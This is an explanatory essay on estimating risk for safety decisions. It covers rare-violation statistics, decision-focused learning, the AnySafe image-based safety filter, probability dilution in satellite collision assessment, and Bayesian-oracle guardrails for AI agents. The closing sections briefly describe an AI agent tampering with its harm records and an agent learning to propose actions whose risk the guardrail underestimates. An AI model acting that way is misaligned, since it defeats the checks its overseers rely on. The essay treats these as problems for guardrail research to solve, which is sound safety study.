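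Ng and Jordan then compared the methods on 15 standard datasets, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each into training and test data. Naive Bayes typically did better with few training examples, and logistic regression caught up with or overtook it as the number grew. The exceptions were mainly small datasets, which may have had too few examples for logistic regression to catch up.

### Ten violations in ten thousand runs

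These results don't transfer directly to rare hazards, because Ng and Jordan's proof assumes that each class makes up at least a fixed share of the examples. With a violation rate of 1 in 1,000, 10,000 runs contain only about ten violations. Naive Bayes would have to learn from those ten what the readings look like before a violation.

Even the overall risk is uncertain, because ten violations in 10,000 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. If the runs are divided equally among five actions, each action has about two violations, too few to show which is most dangerous.

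Estimating the state first doesn't automatically help. Suppose a pump overheats in 2% of runs, an overheated pump leaks with probability 0.05, and a pump at normal temperature never leaks. In 10,000 runs, about 200 pumps overheat and ten of them leak. Estimating the state first gives a risk of 200/10,000 × 10/200, which equals the 10/10,000 from counting leaks directly.

Estimating the state first helps because engineers can learn separately how often pumps overheat and how often overheated pumps leak. If they deliberately overheat pumps in 1,000 tests, they will see about 50 leaks. Combining the leak rate from these tests with the frequency of overheating in normal use reduces the typical error from about 32% of the true risk to 15%. They would need about 42,000 runs to reach the same accuracy by counting leaks in normal use.

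This works only if overheating in the tests resembles overheating in use and leaks have no other important cause. If a loose seal also causes leaks in 1 of every 1,000 runs at any temperature, the true risk is about 0.002, but the engineers' calculation still gives about 0.001. More overheating tests won't correct the error, but the leak rate measured directly in normal use will approach the true risk.

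### Fitting a model to the data or to the decision

A designer can also keep a model but train it for the decision it will inform. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three approaches:

- Estimate-then-optimise fits a model to the data by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed data as probable as possible. It then chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost under that model.
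- Integrated estimation and optimisation chooses the version of the model whose decisions would have cost least on the past data. This is a form of decision-focused learning.
- Sample average approximation uses no model and chooses the decision that would have cost least on the past data.

Suppose a plant's daily demand for emergency coolant follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 litres, so most days need less than that and a few need far more. Each unused litre costs 1 and each missing litre costs 99, so the plant should keep enough coolant to meet demand on 99% of days. The table shows what happens with unlimited data if the designer correctly assumes an exponential distribution or wrongly assumes a Gaussian one.

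| Model and training | Coolant kept | Days with a shortage | Average daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, either method | 46.1 litres | 1% | 46.1 |
| Gaussian, estimate first | 33.3 litres | 3.6% | 59.2 |
| Gaussian, trained for the decision | 46.1 litres | 1% | 46.1 |

The Gaussian that best fits all the data has a mean and standard deviation of 10, and it underestimates how often demand is very high. Training for the decision instead adjusts the Gaussian until its 99th percentile is correct, which makes it fit ordinary days worse.

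When the model is correct, estimating first makes better use of limited data. Every day's demand helps to estimate the mean, which determines the whole exponential distribution. Training for the decision depends mostly on how many days have demand above the chosen reserve, and few do. With 1,000 days of data, estimating first costs on average roughly 0.1 more than the best reserve, and training for the decision costs roughly 0.5 more.

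Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for smooth problems with enough data. They compare the methods by regret, the expected cost above that of the best decision. If the model family contains the true distribution, estimate-then-optimise does best, followed by the integrated approach and then sample averaging. A higher-ranked method is no more likely than a lower-ranked one to exceed any given amount of regret. Estimate-then-optimise does best because regret near the best decision depends on the squared errors in the estimated parameters, and maximum likelihood makes these errors as small as possible in large samples.

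If the model family doesn't contain the true distribution, the ranking of the two approaches reverses. Maximum likelihood finds the distribution in the family that is closest overall to the true one, but this may not lead to the best decision, and more data can't remove the resulting regret. The integrated approach can also have some permanent regret, but never more than estimate-then-optimise does.

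In the coolant example, a wrong model costs about 13 a day, while the less efficient training method costs 0.4. A designer who doubts the model therefore has good reason to train for the decision. But comparing a learned risk with a hard limit doesn't meet the smoothness conditions, because a tiny error in the risk can change which actions are allowed.

### What if the model is only slightly wrong?

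*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes a gradual change in which method is best as the model becomes less accurate, whereas the 2023 result, taken literally, implies a switch as soon as the model is wrong at all. The paper divides regret into a permanent part, a part that shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, and a part that shrinks in proportion to the amount of data. The integrated approach is at least as good as estimating first on the first two parts, whatever the model, but estimating first can be better on the third, which matters most when the model is nearly right.

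When the model is slightly wrong, estimating first can also make extremely large regrets less likely. This isn't necessarily a safety advantage, because the probability is over possible training datasets. A large regret means that an unlucky dataset led to a decision with a high average cost, not that a particular run ended in an accident. An accident's severity affects regret only through the cost function.

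*Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) gives evidence that training for the decision helps when the model is wrong. It tests methods that choose robust transport plans, which allow for errors in the predicted costs. All the methods used linear models, while the true relationship became increasingly nonlinear. As the mismatch grew, the method trained on the robust plans it would use lost less performance than the others. A similar method, trained without accounting for robustness, predicted the costs more accurately but chose plans that were no better and often worse.

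Most of this research concerns uncertain costs, but in safety problems the constraint itself is often uncertain. The 2023 results allow only constraints that are known in advance. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) considers constraints that depend on unknown quantities, so a plan may turn out to be impossible. A fixed rule corrects the plan once the true values are known, and regret is the extra cost of the corrected plan. This suits a delivery route, which a driver can change when a road is closed, but not an insulin dose, which can't be reversed.

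### When the definition of harm changes

A direct predictor may have to change when the safety requirement does. If it outputs a probability instead of a safe-or-unsafe answer for one threshold, the designer can change the risk limit without retraining it. But a longer time horizon changes the training labels, so the predictor would need retraining.

Retraining doesn't always require new experiments. If the records contain glucose readings and not just the labels "safe" and "unsafe", the designer can relabel the records for a new threshold. But the records will usually contain fewer examples of a more severe harm, and the designer can't relabel records that lack the relevant quantity.

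An agent can use its belief to estimate a new risk if the belief covers the relevant state. Suppose the machine's designer becomes concerned about bearing damage, which occurs with probability 0.02 in a warm machine, 0.30 in a hot one and 0 in a cool one. Under belief A, the risk is 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.02. The agent doesn't have to learn to estimate the temperature again, but someone still has to find out how often each temperature damages the bearings. If damage depends on vibration instead, a belief about temperature may be of little use.

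### AnySafe: choosing the constraint at run time

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, offer a compromise. They extend Nakamura and colleagues' image-based safety filter so that a user can show the robot a picture of the outcome to avoid. The robot doesn't keep a probability for every state, but its filter isn't tied to one definition of failure either. The method has three main steps:

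1. A small network called a projector converts the learned representations of the current scene and the user's picture into a form in which similar failures are close together.
2. Conformal prediction sets how similar the two must be to count as a failure, using pairs of images that people have labelled.
3. The filter learns a safety value for many possible constraints by treating random images from the training data as outcomes to avoid. It estimates how similar the scene will become to the forbidden image even if the robot responds as well as possible.

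The first test used a simulated car that moved at a constant 1 m/s and could only steer. It had to stay at least 0.5 m from a chosen position. The researchers trained the world model on 4,000 sequences of images without failure labels, but used the car's true positions to train the projector. They tested the filter's judgements with 50 constraint images and its steering from 250 starting points from which the car could stay safe.

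| Filter | Constraint | Unsafe states rated safe | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | Fixed | 3.0% | 96.0% |
| True state | Chosen at run time | 5.0% | 98.8% |
| Images | Fixed | 4.1% | 90.8% |
| Images (AnySafe) | Chosen at run time | 8.2% | 92.4% |
| Images, without the projector | Chosen at run time | 48.0% | 83.6% |

The third column gives the reported false positive rates. Agrawal and colleagues' other figures imply that "safe" is the positive outcome, so a false positive is an unsafe case classified as safe, which is the dangerous kind of error. AnySafe's rate was twice that of the fixed image-based filter, although it kept the car safe from four more starting points. The fixed filters were tested only with a forbidden region in the centre of the area, so the test doesn't show how the two designs compare across all constraints.

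Giving the filter only the projector's output instead of the original representation reduced the share of safe runs from 92.4% to 50.4%. The output was enough to recognise a failure because the projector had kept the car's position, which determines how close it is to the forbidden region. But the projector had discarded the car's heading, which determines where it will go next, and the filter needs that to avoid a failure.

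Users can also change the size of the forbidden region without retraining. With radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's average closest distances were 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, but it still failed in 9%, 12% and 8% of runs. The conformal guarantee covers only how reliably the filter recognises similar images, not errors in the safety value, which has to predict the car's future.

In a physical test of AnySafe, a robot arm swept chocolates across a table while the filter kept them out of a region shown in a picture. The researchers replayed 30 recorded sweeps that headed for different forbidden regions. AnySafe apparently let the chocolates come too close less than 2% of the time, and did better than a set of three fixed filters, each trained for one region. When the picture showed a region between two of the trained ones, AnySafe detected the danger and none of the fixed filters did. This shows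 the benefit of choosing the constraint at run time, but the fixed filters had no training on most of the regions in between.

AnySafe can adapt only to the kinds of images its world model was trained on. It also needs detailed labels to learn which failures are similar. A user could point out a new forbidden part of the table, but couldn't use an ordinary photograph to forbid overheated wax.

### Computing, checking and correcting the model

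A direct predictor usually takes less computation to run, as the glucose experiments showed, because it doesn't have to update a belief or simulate possible futures. But training can take more computation, because decision-focused learning often has to solve the decision problem again each time the model changes, while estimate-then-optimise can fit the model once and then solve the problem. Elmachtoub and colleagues note that the computation both approaches need depends on the type of model. If the objective's expected value has no simple formula, the designer may have to estimate it from simulated samples.

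Direct risk predictions are hard to check when violations are rare. A tester needs about 3,000 runs without a violation to show with 95% confidence that an action's risk is below 1 in 1,000, and each action needs its own test. A state estimate is easier to test because engineers can compare an estimated temperature with a thermometer on every run. But a model that estimates temperature accurately can still have the wrong leak rate or omit a cause of leaks.

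Designers can check a model by counting violations directly, even when there are too few to train a detailed predictor. In the pump example, the model that omits the loose seal predicts ten leaks in 10,000 runs, but the real pumps leak about 20 times. If the model were right, 20 or more leaks would occur only about 0.3% of the time, so the engineers would have good reason to look for a missing cause.

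## Can a risk computed from a full belief still mislead?

Satellite operators rely on a probability of collision, which they calculate from a full belief about where two objects will be when they are closest. Even a correct calculation can mislead, because poor tracking data can make a dangerous encounter look safe. Engineers can check a pump's calculated risk by counting leaks, but satellite collisions are too rare for operators to do the same.

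### Probability dilution

Suppose tracking data predict that a satellite will pass 200 m from a piece of debris. The two will collide if their centres come within 20 m, the sum of their radii. The operator's belief about their relative position is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ in each direction across the plane of the encounter. If σ is much larger than the combined radius R, the probability of a collision is approximately

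R²/(2σ²) × exp(−d²/(2σ²))

where d is the predicted miss distance. As σ grows, the exponential rises, because larger errors make it more plausible that the true distance is close to zero. But R²/(2σ²) falls, because the belief spreads over a larger area while the collision zone stays the same size. The probability peaks when σ is d/√2, or 141 m here, and then declines.

NASA's current *Spacecraft Conjunction Assessment and Collision Avoidance Best Practices Handbook* recommends that operators act to avoid a collision when its probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. The last column of the table gives the chance that an operator using this threshold would get no alert if the two objects were heading for a direct collision.

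| Uncertainty (σ) | Calculated probability for a predicted miss of 200 m | Chance of no alert before a direct collision |
|---|---|---|
| 52 m | 0.00005 | 0.1% |
| 141 m | 0.0037 | 1% |
| 500 m | 0.0007 | 12.5% |
| 1,000 m | 0.0002 | 50% |
| 2,000 m | 0.00005 | 100% |

The formula gives only a rough value in the first row, where σ is closest to R. With an uncertainty of 2,000 m, the probability is half the threshold. If better data reduced the uncertainty to 141 m and the predicted distance stayed the same, the probability would be 37 times the threshold. Researchers call this effect "probability dilution".

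Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, note that the uncertainty in a satellite's predicted position is usually hundreds of metres and can reach kilometres more than a week ahead. Recalculating the path from worse data doesn't move the satellite, so it doesn't make a collision less likely. They point out that dilution would make sense if the path itself were random. For example, if a satellite on course to collide had a faulty thruster that fired in a random direction, a stronger thrust would make it more likely to escape.

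### The false confidence theorem

When two objects are heading for a direct collision, the predicted miss distance is entirely tracking error. The chance that this error keeps the calculated collision probability below an alert threshold T is 2Tσ²/R², capped at 1, which gives the last column of the table. Once σ exceeds about 1,414 m, even a predicted miss distance of zero can't trigger an alert.

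Balch and colleagues did this calculation for a threshold of 0.00044, which NASA's collision-risk team used at the time. When σ was 20 times the combined radius, an operator had a 64.8% chance of an alert before a direct collision. When σ was more than about 34 times the radius, the chance was zero. A lower threshold makes an alert more likely, but no single threshold gives the same chance of an alert in every encounter, because σ varies.

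Their theorem generalises the problem to almost any continuous belief that someone infers from data. Choose any level of confidence and any probability, both below 1. There is always a false proposition in which the belief will have at least that confidence, with at least that probability. The proof is short:

1. Draw a region around the true value. The belief has a limited density, so a small enough region will almost always receive a probability below, say, 0.01.
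2. "The true value lies outside this region" is then a false proposition, and the belief almost always gives it a probability above 0.99.

More data may shrink the region but can't eliminate it. The theorem shows only that such propositions exist, and most of them may be of no interest. Balch and colleagues say that analysts have to check in each case whether any of them matter. In the satellite example, the false proposition is "the objects will not collide", and the operator wants to know whether they will.

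They trace the problem to the rule that probabilities add up to 1, so any confidence withheld from "collision" goes to "no collision". Their alternative lets an operator withhold confidence from both. The operator draws a region around each object's predicted position and manoeuvres if the regions overlap, after allowing for the objects' size. If each region contains the true position 99.9% of the time, the operator will fail to act on at most about 0.23% of impending collisions. This assumes the tracking errors are Gaussian and unbiased. Worse data make the regions larger, which leads to more manoeuvres instead of fewer.

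### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian can answer that the last column of the table assumes the objects will collide, which the operator doesn't know. The operator needs to know how often encounters with such data end in a collision. If the belief is well calibrated, 20,000 encounters with a probability of 0.00005 will include about one collision. Being confidently wrong about that one case doesn't make any of the probabilities a mistake, just as a winning lottery ticket doesn't show that its odds were miscalculated.

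On this view, poor data lower the calculated risk of each encounter without reducing the total number of collisions. Suppose better tracking reduced σ from 2,000 m to 100 m in those 20,000 encounters. Only about 260 would then exceed NASA's threshold, but they would account for 99.5% of the collision risk. The operator could avoid nearly all of that risk with about 260 manoeuvres, whereas with the original data it would take 20,000 to avoid one collision.

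This reply depends on good calibration. Balch and colleagues accept that a probability based on the real frequencies of different encounters might itself count as a frequency. But the calculation also assumes that the stated σ is correct. If an operator believes σ is 52 m when it is actually 104 m, the probability should be about 0.003, more than 60 times the reported 0.00005. An agent with a full belief can't detect this error from the belief alone.

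Balch and colleagues conclude that "the frequentists are right and the Bayesians are wrong" about such probabilities, but the theorem doesn't settle that dispute because the two sides measure different things. An operator who wants to minimise expected losses needs the probability of a collision given the data. Limiting the share of impending collisions that go unnoticed instead requires a rule with a known error rate, such as the overlap rule.

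### What satellite operators do

*Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for "Dilution Region" Events* (Hejduk, Snow and Newman, 2019) compares the problem to judging whether two cars in a large car park are side by side. An observer who knows that the cars are at opposite ends can be confident that they aren't. If the observer knows only that both cars are somewhere in the car park, it is still unlikely that they are side by side, but there is no evidence that they are apart. The researchers, who work on NASA's collision-risk programme, therefore classify a low probability as "safe" if the data are good and as "no conclusion" if the data are poor.

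They recommend not manoeuvring in either case. A manoeuvre can go wrong, for example if a thruster sticks, and it interrupts the satellite's work. They also estimated that about 95% of the debris large enough to end a mission was too small to track, so operators were already accepting much larger risks. That comparison is a weak reason for ignoring a risk an operator could avoid, and the number of extra manoeuvres needed to avoid it is a better one.

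Hejduk and colleagues examined about 11,000 encounters involving 12 NASA spacecraft in 2017 and 2018. They counted how many of the encounters with diluted probabilities would have required action under each of three rules. The "maximum probability" rule reduces σ until the probability peaks, which gives 0.0037 for the example with a predicted miss of 200 m. In this study, the overlap rule requires a 95% region for the objects' relative position to stay clear of the collision zone.

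| Time before closest approach | Calculated probability above 1 in 10,000 | Maximum probability above 1 in 10,000 | Overlap with the 95% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |

One day before closest approach, the overlap rule would have required ten times as many manoeuvres as the usual threshold. Hejduk and colleagues consider this unsustainable. These counts do not measure how many collisions each rule would prevent.

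NASA's handbook lists Balch and colleagues' approach among the more conservative methods and encourages operators to use such a method if it suits their risk tolerance. It also tells them to check whether the data are good enough to act on, since a manoeuvre based on bad data can make a collision more likely. The collision probability usually falls as more tracking data arrive, so operators may wait, although a later manoeuvre has to be larger. NASA's *Step 2*, a web page on assessing close approaches, sets a much lower threshold of 1 in 10 million for encounters that merit attention.

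### When the agent doesn't know which theory is true

Satellite operators know the laws of motion well and are mostly uncertain about positions. Other agents may also be unsure how the world works. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers an AI system that keeps a probability for each of many possible theories of the world. A type of safety filter called a guardrail uses these theories to decide whether to block a proposed action.

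Suppose four theories were equally likely at the start, and the data have since led to these probabilities:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Probability that the action causes harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.01 | 0.0090 |
| 2 | 0.080 | 0.05 | 0.0040 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.50 | 0.0095 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 |

The average risk is the sum of the products, about 0.023, so a guardrail with a limit of 0.06 would allow the action. For a single action, this is the right figure for calculating expected harm. But if the system repeats the action 1,000 times without learning from the results, it should expect about 10 harmful outcomes if theory 1 is true and about 500 if theory 3 is true, rather than about 23. Repetition doesn't average out the uncertainty, because the same theory is true every time.

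Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. Averaging the members' predictions can hide a correct warning from a minority. A guardrail can instead use the most cautious prediction among the theories that are still plausible. This resembles worst-case control over a set of possible states, except that the guardrail leaves out theories that the data have made too improbable.

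### Bounding the risk under the true theory

In the simpler case, each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. The guardrail finds the theory with the highest product in the table and uses that theory's probability of harm. Here that is theory 3, which gives a probability of harm of 0.50, so the guardrail blocks the action.

With enough data, this figure is at least as high as the true risk. The true theory eventually becomes and remains the most probable one. Any other theory with a higher product must then assign a higher probability to harm, because the theory itself is less probable. The proof requires a countable set of distinct theories, including the true one, which must start with a non-zero probability. It doesn't establish how much data is enough.

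An agent's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they aren't independent, and the true theory may then never become the most probable. Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value. This holds because the reciprocal of this probability doesn't rise on average, so the chance that the reciprocal ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ.

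In the example, each theory started at 0.25. If δ is 0.05, the true theory will stay above 0.0125 with probability at least 95%. Theory 4 has fallen below this level, so the guardrail can ignore it. The highest risk among the other three theories is 0.50.

The formal rule ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's starting probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest risk given by any theory it keeps is at least the true risk for every action at all times. Raising 1 − δ from 95% to 99.9% would mean choosing an α below 0.00025, which would bring back theory 4 and raise the bound to 0.90.

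### How much of the belief does the bound need?

The guardrail doesn't need all of the full belief over theories. Once it has found the plausible set, the probabilities within the set don't affect the bound. Finding the set requires only relative probabilities, so the guardrail can skip the final division in Bayes' rule.

The guardrail can also discard a theory permanently once it drops out of the set. The guarantee already implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory never drops out, and removing other theories only makes it easier for the true one to stay in. But the guardrail still needs the relative probabilities of the remaining theories to update the set, so the highest risk alone isn't an information state.

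This saving may not make the calculation easier. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the probabilities alone. The designer also has to choose α without knowing which theory is true. With a million equally likely theories and a δ of 0.05, α has to be below 0.00000005, so the set may include many improbable theories.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game with ten actions, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden list determined which features earned a reward, and each reward included random noise. If a reward was too high, the game "exploded" and ended. This rule represents cases where what the user wants, such as profit, conflicts with safety. There were 1,024 possible lists, all equally likely at first, and the agent could take up to 25 actions.

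Over 10,000 games, the guardrail for the general case blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. It blocked very little when α was close to 1, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The guardrail designed for independent data was also very cautious, although the game didn't meet its assumptions.

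The theorem gives 95% assurance in this game only if α is below about 0.00005, and it guarantees nothing if α is above 1/1,024. At larger values of α, the bound held more often than the theorem requires, mostly because the guardrail overestimated the risk of the less dangerous actions. However, when an action had a true risk of 0.5, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that risk.

The choice of limit mattered too. With a limit of 0.1, even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions, since 25 actions that each carry a 10% risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one.

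### What if the true theory is missing?

In the game, the true list was always among the 1,024 that the agent considered. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online essay, objects that nobody can check this condition in an open-ended setting. To check it, a designer would have to show that the system's theories describe the world well enough to predict harm, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The essay adds that if the condition fails, no weaker version of the bound applies.

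Bengio and colleagues offer a partial fallback for independent data. If the true theory is missing, the probabilities concentrate on the theories closest to it in relative entropy, a measure of how well they predict the observations. But the closest theory can be wrong about harm. A theory that omits a pump's loose seal may predict every temperature reading correctly and miss half the leaks. Bengio's corresponding assumption in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* is a "sufficiently broad prior", meaning that the system starts with a wide enough range of theories. He expects more computing power to bring estimated probabilities closer to the exact ones, but this wouldn't supply a missing theory.

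The objection is right about the theorem as stated, but a guardrail can be safe without the true theory if it includes one that stays plausible and predicts at least as much harm. A designer could therefore add pessimistic theories, such as one in which an unknown fault sometimes causes leaks. However, some pessimistic theories fit the data no matter how much is collected, and they would make the guardrail block harmless actions indefinitely. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

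Keeping several theories can also protect against faulty records. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the system's records show harm. While the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. With a small enough α, the plausible set is likely to keep both. If tampering with the records counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

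Several other problems remain open. A practical guardrail would need fast ways to estimate the probabilities and find the most cautious plausible theory before each action. Complete theories of the world may be too large to use, so Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial explanations, such as people's accounts of what could go wrong. Someone also has to translate a written safety rule into a probability of harm. A neural network's estimates will contain errors, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose risk the network underestimates.

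### What should accompany a risk figure?

In the satellite example, uncertainties of 52 m and 2,000 m both give a probability of about 0.00005. An operator who receives only that number can't tell whether good data show a probable miss or poor data show very little. Reporting σ as well separates the two cases. Reporting the highest probability that a smaller σ would give for the same predicted distance also separates them, because it is 0.00005 in the first case and 0.0037 in the second. But new tracking usually changes the predicted distance as well, so the true worst case could be higher than 0.0037.

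In *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, Newman (2025) explains that NASA and the US Department of Defense can calculate different collision probabilities for the same encounter because they use different data, and that neither figure is wrong.

For the action with four possible theories, a guardrail could report both the average risk of 0.023 and the highest plausible risk of 0.50, along with the α that defines "plausible". If the action can wait, the gap between these figures is a reason to check whether theory 3 is true. If the system must decide now, the higher figure deserves more weight when the harm would be irreversible or the system will repeat the action many times.
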